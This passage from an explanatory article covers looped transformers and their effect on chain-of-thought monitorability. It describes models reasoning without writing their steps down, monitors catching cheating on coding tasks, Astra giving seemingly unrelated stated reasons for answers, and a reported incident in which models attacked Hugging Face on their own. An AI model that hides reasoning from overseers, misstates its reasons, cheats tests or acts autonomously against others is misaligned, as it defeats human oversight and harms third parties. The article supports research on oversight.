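Here L is the prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity. N₁ counts the weights in layers that run once, N₂ the weights inside the loop, r the number of loops and D the training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, with E = 1.57, a = 0.20 and b = 0.37. The important one is the exponent φ, which sets how much the extra runs of a block are worth, from nothing at φ = 0 to as much as separate blocks at φ = 1. The fit gave 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so running a block four times is worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks.

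For example, the looped counterpart of an ordinary 20-layer model with a billion parameters, with r = 4, stores eight layers, of which four run once and four run four times. It has 410 million parameters but predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, or (4 + 1.9 × 4)/20 = 58% of a billion. Training it takes as much compute as training the billion-parameter model.

The exponent depends on the model's design and training. It rose to 0.65 when two parallel streams carried information between loops, and fell to 0.38 when training backpropagated gradients through only the later half of the loops.

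Schwethelm and colleagues then fitted the same equation to downstream tasks, using the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. The exponent was 0.58 for recall and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so looping hurts less when the answer is in the prompt. For math and the primitives, designs differed no more than repeated runs of one design did. In a larger pair of models, the looped one was worse by 0.081 on recall, 0.050 on reading and 0.028 on math, and better by 0.005 on the primitives. The task groups rank in the same order as in 2025, but looping has no clear advantage on any of them, and the comparison uses only one run per model.

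Recall suffers most, probably because a looped model has fewer parameters in which to store facts. According to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper on the Ouro models, looped and ordinary models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped ones are much better at combining facts. A model with a quarter of the weights therefore has room for about a quarter of the facts, however often it loops.

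The better-known Ouro result is that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. This comparison doesn't control for parameters or compute. With four loops, the smaller Ouro model uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 5.6 billion parameters. The comparison also includes models from other developers, such as Qwen3.

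A similar caution applies to a newer design, in which later loops can read keys and values from earlier ones. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with OLMo3, an ordinary architecture, using models of equal size trained on 400 billion tokens each. At 700 million parameters, the looped model scored 2.5 points higher on average over ten tasks and needed 1.7 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. But repeating layers increases the compute needed per token, so the saving in training compute must be smaller and could disappear. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that looped models should also be compared with ordinary ones at the same total training compute, because using that compute for more parameters may work better.

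### More loops in training and at test time

Saunshi and colleagues also varied the number of loops. They trained four-layer blocks with 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 loops, and ordinary models with the same effective depths. In both cases a simple formula fitted the scores:

accuracy = α · log(effective depth) + β.

Every doubling of depth adds the same number of points, so each further loop adds less than the one before. The slope α measures how much a task group benefits from depth. On the primitives, α was 1.19 times as large for looped models as for ordinary ones, so adding depth by looping helped more than adding new layers.

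The paper compares this curve to the way accuracy grows with the length of a chain of thought. But a trained model can produce a longer chain of thought without retraining, whereas each loop count here required training a new model. The curve therefore doesn't show what happens when a user adds loops to a finished model.

Adding loops after training has worked much less well. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Ouro model beyond its usual four loops. By the eighth, its accuracy on GSM8K had dropped 20.47% from its peak.

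They traced the problem in small models trained on addition. A transformer rescales its lists of numbers at certain points to keep them in range. In the common design, which rescales only the input to each half-layer, the lists kept growing with every loop until the answers were wrong. In models that also rescale the output, the lists stayed in range but often settled into a state that gave wrong answers.

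Their remedy, STARS, varies the number of loops during training and penalizes blocks that amplify small changes in the lists, so that the lists tend to settle on a useful fixed point. On GSM8K, STARS made the peak 4.01% higher and extra loops less harmful, but accuracy still fell after the peak, with a drop of 8.26% after eight loops.

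## Latent thoughts and reasoning that is not written down

A looped model can carry intermediate results from one loop to the next without writing them down. Saunshi and colleagues proved that such latent thoughts can, in principle, replace a written chain of thought. Whether this happens in trained models matters for safety, because developers read models' chains of thought to check for misbehavior.

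### A chain of thought inside the loop

A model that writes a chain of thought also runs the same weights repeatedly, producing one new token per run. Saunshi and colleagues therefore treat chain of thought as a kind of looping that produces a single thought per loop. Their Theorem 5.4 proves that if an ordinary L-layer transformer reads n tokens and then writes m more, the last of which is its answer, some looped transformer can reach the same answer in m loops without writing anything in between. The looped model's block needs only a fixed number of layers beyond L, a few more attention heads and a little more width.

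The construction has five parts:

1. After the n input tokens come m dummy tokens, which provide blank positions for the reasoning.
2. Every position keeps a loop counter, as in Theorem 5.2, which tells the feed-forward network which position is due for an update.
3. On loop t, the block runs the original model's layers. The list at position n + t − 1 then holds what the original model would use to choose its next token.
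4. Extra layers make that choice internally. They find the most probable token and replace the list with that token's embedding.
5. An attention head passes the embedding to position n + t, where the next loop reads it as if the model had written it. Every other position returns to the value it had before the loop.

With ten input tokens and five reasoning tokens, the first loop fills position 11, the second fills position 12, and the fifth puts the answer in position 15.

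The latent thoughts in this proof are ordinary tokens stored at the dummy positions, where anyone who inspected them could read them. Nothing in particular would lead a trained model to store its intermediate results in such a readable form. Like the earlier proofs, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It also assumes deterministic decoding, where the original model always takes the most probable token. Language models often draw tokens at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities.

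The simulation doesn't save time either. It needs one loop per written token, so it runs at least as many layers in sequence as chain of thought does. It also takes more computation. An ordinary model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each token goes through the layers only once. Ten input tokens and five reasoning tokens take about 15 position-passes. The looped model sends all 15 positions through its block five times, which makes 75. In general, with n input tokens and m reasoning tokens, the ordinary model needs about n + m position-passes and the looped model needs m(n + m), so simulating a chain of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 times as much computation as writing it. A program could skip the positions that don't change, but it would then process one new token at a time, as chain of thought does.

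Looped transformers are more useful when they don't imitate written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows what each method can do that the other can't. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 operations arranged in ten levels, and each operation needs only results from lower levels. One loop can complete a whole level, so about ten loops are enough, while a chain of thought that writes one result at a time needs about 1,000 steps. Written reasoning does better when randomness helps, because a model that samples its tokens can run a randomized algorithm, for instance to estimate how many solutions certain logical formulas have. A deterministic loop can't match this, assuming that randomness makes some such problems easier. A looped language model that also writes sampled tokens can have both advantages.

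### Looking for the latent steps

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for latent reasoning steps in Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops a four-layer core. They gave it arithmetic problems and converted its internal states into token probabilities at each stage. If Huginn worked through a problem in order, the intermediate result should have become probable before the final answer. They found only limited evidence of this pattern, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. Extra loops also improved accuracy much less than writing out the steps did.

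The Huginn result counts against the idea that looping on ordinary text automatically produces a readable internal chain of thought. But failing to read the steps doesn't prove they are missing, since Sesodia and colleagues' probes also missed most of the steps in one highly accurate model.

Models can be trained to include readable steps in their latent reasoning. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduced a method for this called LOTUS. Earlier latent methods had matched written chains of thought in small models such as GPT-2, but they fell behind above a billion parameters, and the gap widened with size. Fan and colleagues applied LOTUS to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

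LOTUS inserts blocks of placeholder tokens between the question and the answer, roughly one block per expected reasoning step. It runs the whole model over all the placeholders several times and feeds each loop's output into the next. The quantity that training minimizes has two parts:

loss = answer loss + λ · step loss.

The step loss is low when the model's usual output step, applied to each placeholder after the last loop, gives the matching token of a written solution. The answer loss is low when the model can get the right answer from the same internal states. Both losses are necessary. To add 3, 4 and 5, a model might start with 3 + 4 or with 4 + 5, and the step loss alone would allow a mixture of the two because it scores each position separately. The answer loss favors states that fit together. After training, the model writes the answer directly from the placeholders' internal states,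 without turning the steps into text.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, LOTUS came within one point of the same model trained to write its reasoning. Its average was higher on math problems from outside the training set. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than writing the reasoning as compact equations and 6.9 times faster than writing it in ordinary English, because a few loops replaced many tokens written one at a time. When Fan and colleagues converted the final states into tokens, they recovered most of the reference steps and sometimes found valid alternatives that were not in the training solutions.

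Loops can therefore replace written reasoning on school math at this size, given written solutions to learn from. Training directly rewarded readable latent thoughts, so their readability is less reassuring than it looks. A model that learns latent reasoning only from whether its answers are right gets no reward for readability. Even in LOTUS, the answer depends on the full internal states, which may hold information missing from the decoded tokens.

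### From cheap depth to hidden reasoning

According to the safety argument against looping, looping adds depth without adding parameters, and greater depth lets a model take more reasoning steps without writing them down. On this argument, training will lead the model to use those steps for reasoning that overseers need to see, so reading the chain of thought will reveal less.

Each extra pass through a looped model's layers adds depth without adding stored weights, but it still takes computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that looping doesn't shrink the cache of keys and values either, because the same layer produces different ones on each pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation. In a *Fortune* article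 on Astra, Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Closely matched comparisons support a much smaller saving. Raschka describes one from September 2026, SMELT, which held compute per token, total parameters and cache size about equal. Its looped models, which used only two passes, needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same prediction loss.

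The link between depth and unwritten steps is better supported. Within a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. In an ordinary transformer, a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes from this that long chains of serial reasoning have to pass through the chain of thought. Greater effective depth allows more steps between written tokens, but the number is still limited. An ordinary 24-layer model has as much room for unwritten steps as a 4-layer model looped 6 times (4⊗6), so a rule that restricted only looping would still let developers make room for more of these steps by adding ordinary layers.

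Some looped models let users raise the limit after training. Huginn, for example, has an effective depth of 260 with 64 loops. According to Raschka, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, largely levels off after about eight loops, while math and coding benefit from more. Designs that carry internal states from one token to the next make a bigger change. In the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, which Raschka also describes, each token's final internal state feeds into the first layer for the next token. Results can then return to the bottom of the network repeatedly without appearing in the text, so the number of unwritten serial steps can grow with the length of the text, which looping within each token doesn't allow.

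It is much less certain that training will use extra depth for the reasoning that overseers care about. In the 2025 experiments, most of the gain on the reasoning primitives came from direct lookups, and LOTUS had to learn its latent steps from written ones. Depth may also matter less than it seems, because a thought such as "this test has a loophole" takes few steps, and an ordinary model may already have enough depth for it. If such thoughts appear in the chain of thought, training may have inclined the model to write them, and different training could change that without changing the model's depth.

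Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report on an extra training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less revealing. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose chains of thought had not been degraded in this way. However, such training doesn't remove a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

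### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model, citing an anonymous source. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, but if the report is correct, this argument applies to a model in practical use.

The report drew immediate criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if it was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He told Kahn that chains of thought had been among the few ways to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worried about the precedent. He argued that even if OpenAI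 went no further, other companies might, so the industry needed a technical standard for monitorability.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that this implies Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, since GPT-4 could do little in one pass. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka notes that Pachocki's figure would also fit an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

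If the figure is right, it rules out the most extreme fear, that Astra reasons at length without writing anything. How much doubling the depth helps depends on the problem. With the doubling method from the proofs, twice as many loops can combine a million elements instead of a thousand. On problems that a model must solve one step at a time, twice the depth allows only about twice as many steps. The trained loops that Zhang and colleagues studied behaved more like the second case.

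Raschka doubts that looping did much to obscure Astra's reasoning. Astra writes fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the same accuracy, but this could be because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and few people conclude that Sol is dangerously opaque. This plausibly explains why the chains of thought got shorter, but they may still reveal less, because a model that needs fewer written steps also gives an overseer less to read.

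OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has direct evidence on that question. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor. It read records of Astra's work and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. In these tests, nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. The score comes from *Monitoring monitorability*:

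g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of the relevant cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the other cases.

Averaged over all the tests, Astra's chain of thought was less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Monitors that saw both actions and reasoning also did worse with Astra than with Sol, and only those that saw actions alone did better. OpenAI attributes most of the loss to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence, including some that are nearly empty. The results partly support Raschka, since in several tests the gap mostly closed when the chains were equally long. The gap remained in two tests, where a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers but its chain of thought gave seemingly unrelated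 reasons.

Astra can also do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggesting that its time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person takes to do it. A limited increase in depth is unlikely to explain all of this growth, so better-trained weights are probably a large part of the reason. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can disguise reasoning it needs as unrelated text, which suggests that it still writes readable reasoning for tasks too hard to do without a chain of thought.

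### Architecture or better prediction

OpenAI staff have mostly blamed the decline on rising capability. Pachocki said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, made a similar point, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The system card rules out architecture, with some confidence, only as the cause of a rise in controllability. Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its own chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. High controllability makes a chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence, but it doesn't measure how much a model can do without one.

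OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) studied controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model, meaning the model before it learns to act as an assistant. These findings are compatible with Pachocki's statement if monitorability would decline anyway as models improve and certain designs speed up the decline. They do not fit the stronger claim that architecture is irrelevant.

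Newer measurements suggest that perplexity could have a large effect. Pachocki (2026) released perplexity figures for OpenAI's base models on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then steep improvement up to GPT-6.2. The models may not be perfectly comparable because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the test text was limited. Still, Astra came during the period of steep improvement, so better prediction could explain much of its new ability to work without writing its reasoning down.

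That wouldn't rule out looping as a cause, because looping can itself improve perplexity for a given number of parameters, and in SMELT it did so for a given amount of compute. The two causes are hard to separate without training looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data, then comparing what they can do without a chain of thought and how much of their reasoning appears in their chains of thought.

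Tests outside OpenAI also show the decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in UK AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure for shared safety standards, but looping could make it misleading. Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models did better on the reasoning primitives, which call for an immediate answer, than their perplexity would predict. If the same is true of frontier models, two models with equal perplexity could differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down. Later experiments found a smaller advantage or none, so it may not carry over to frontier models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought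 monitorability*, draganover (2026) urges all frontier developers to publish their base models' perplexity alongside their time horizons without a chain of thought. If developers also disclosed effective depth and the number of loops, outsiders could check whether looped models depart from the trend.
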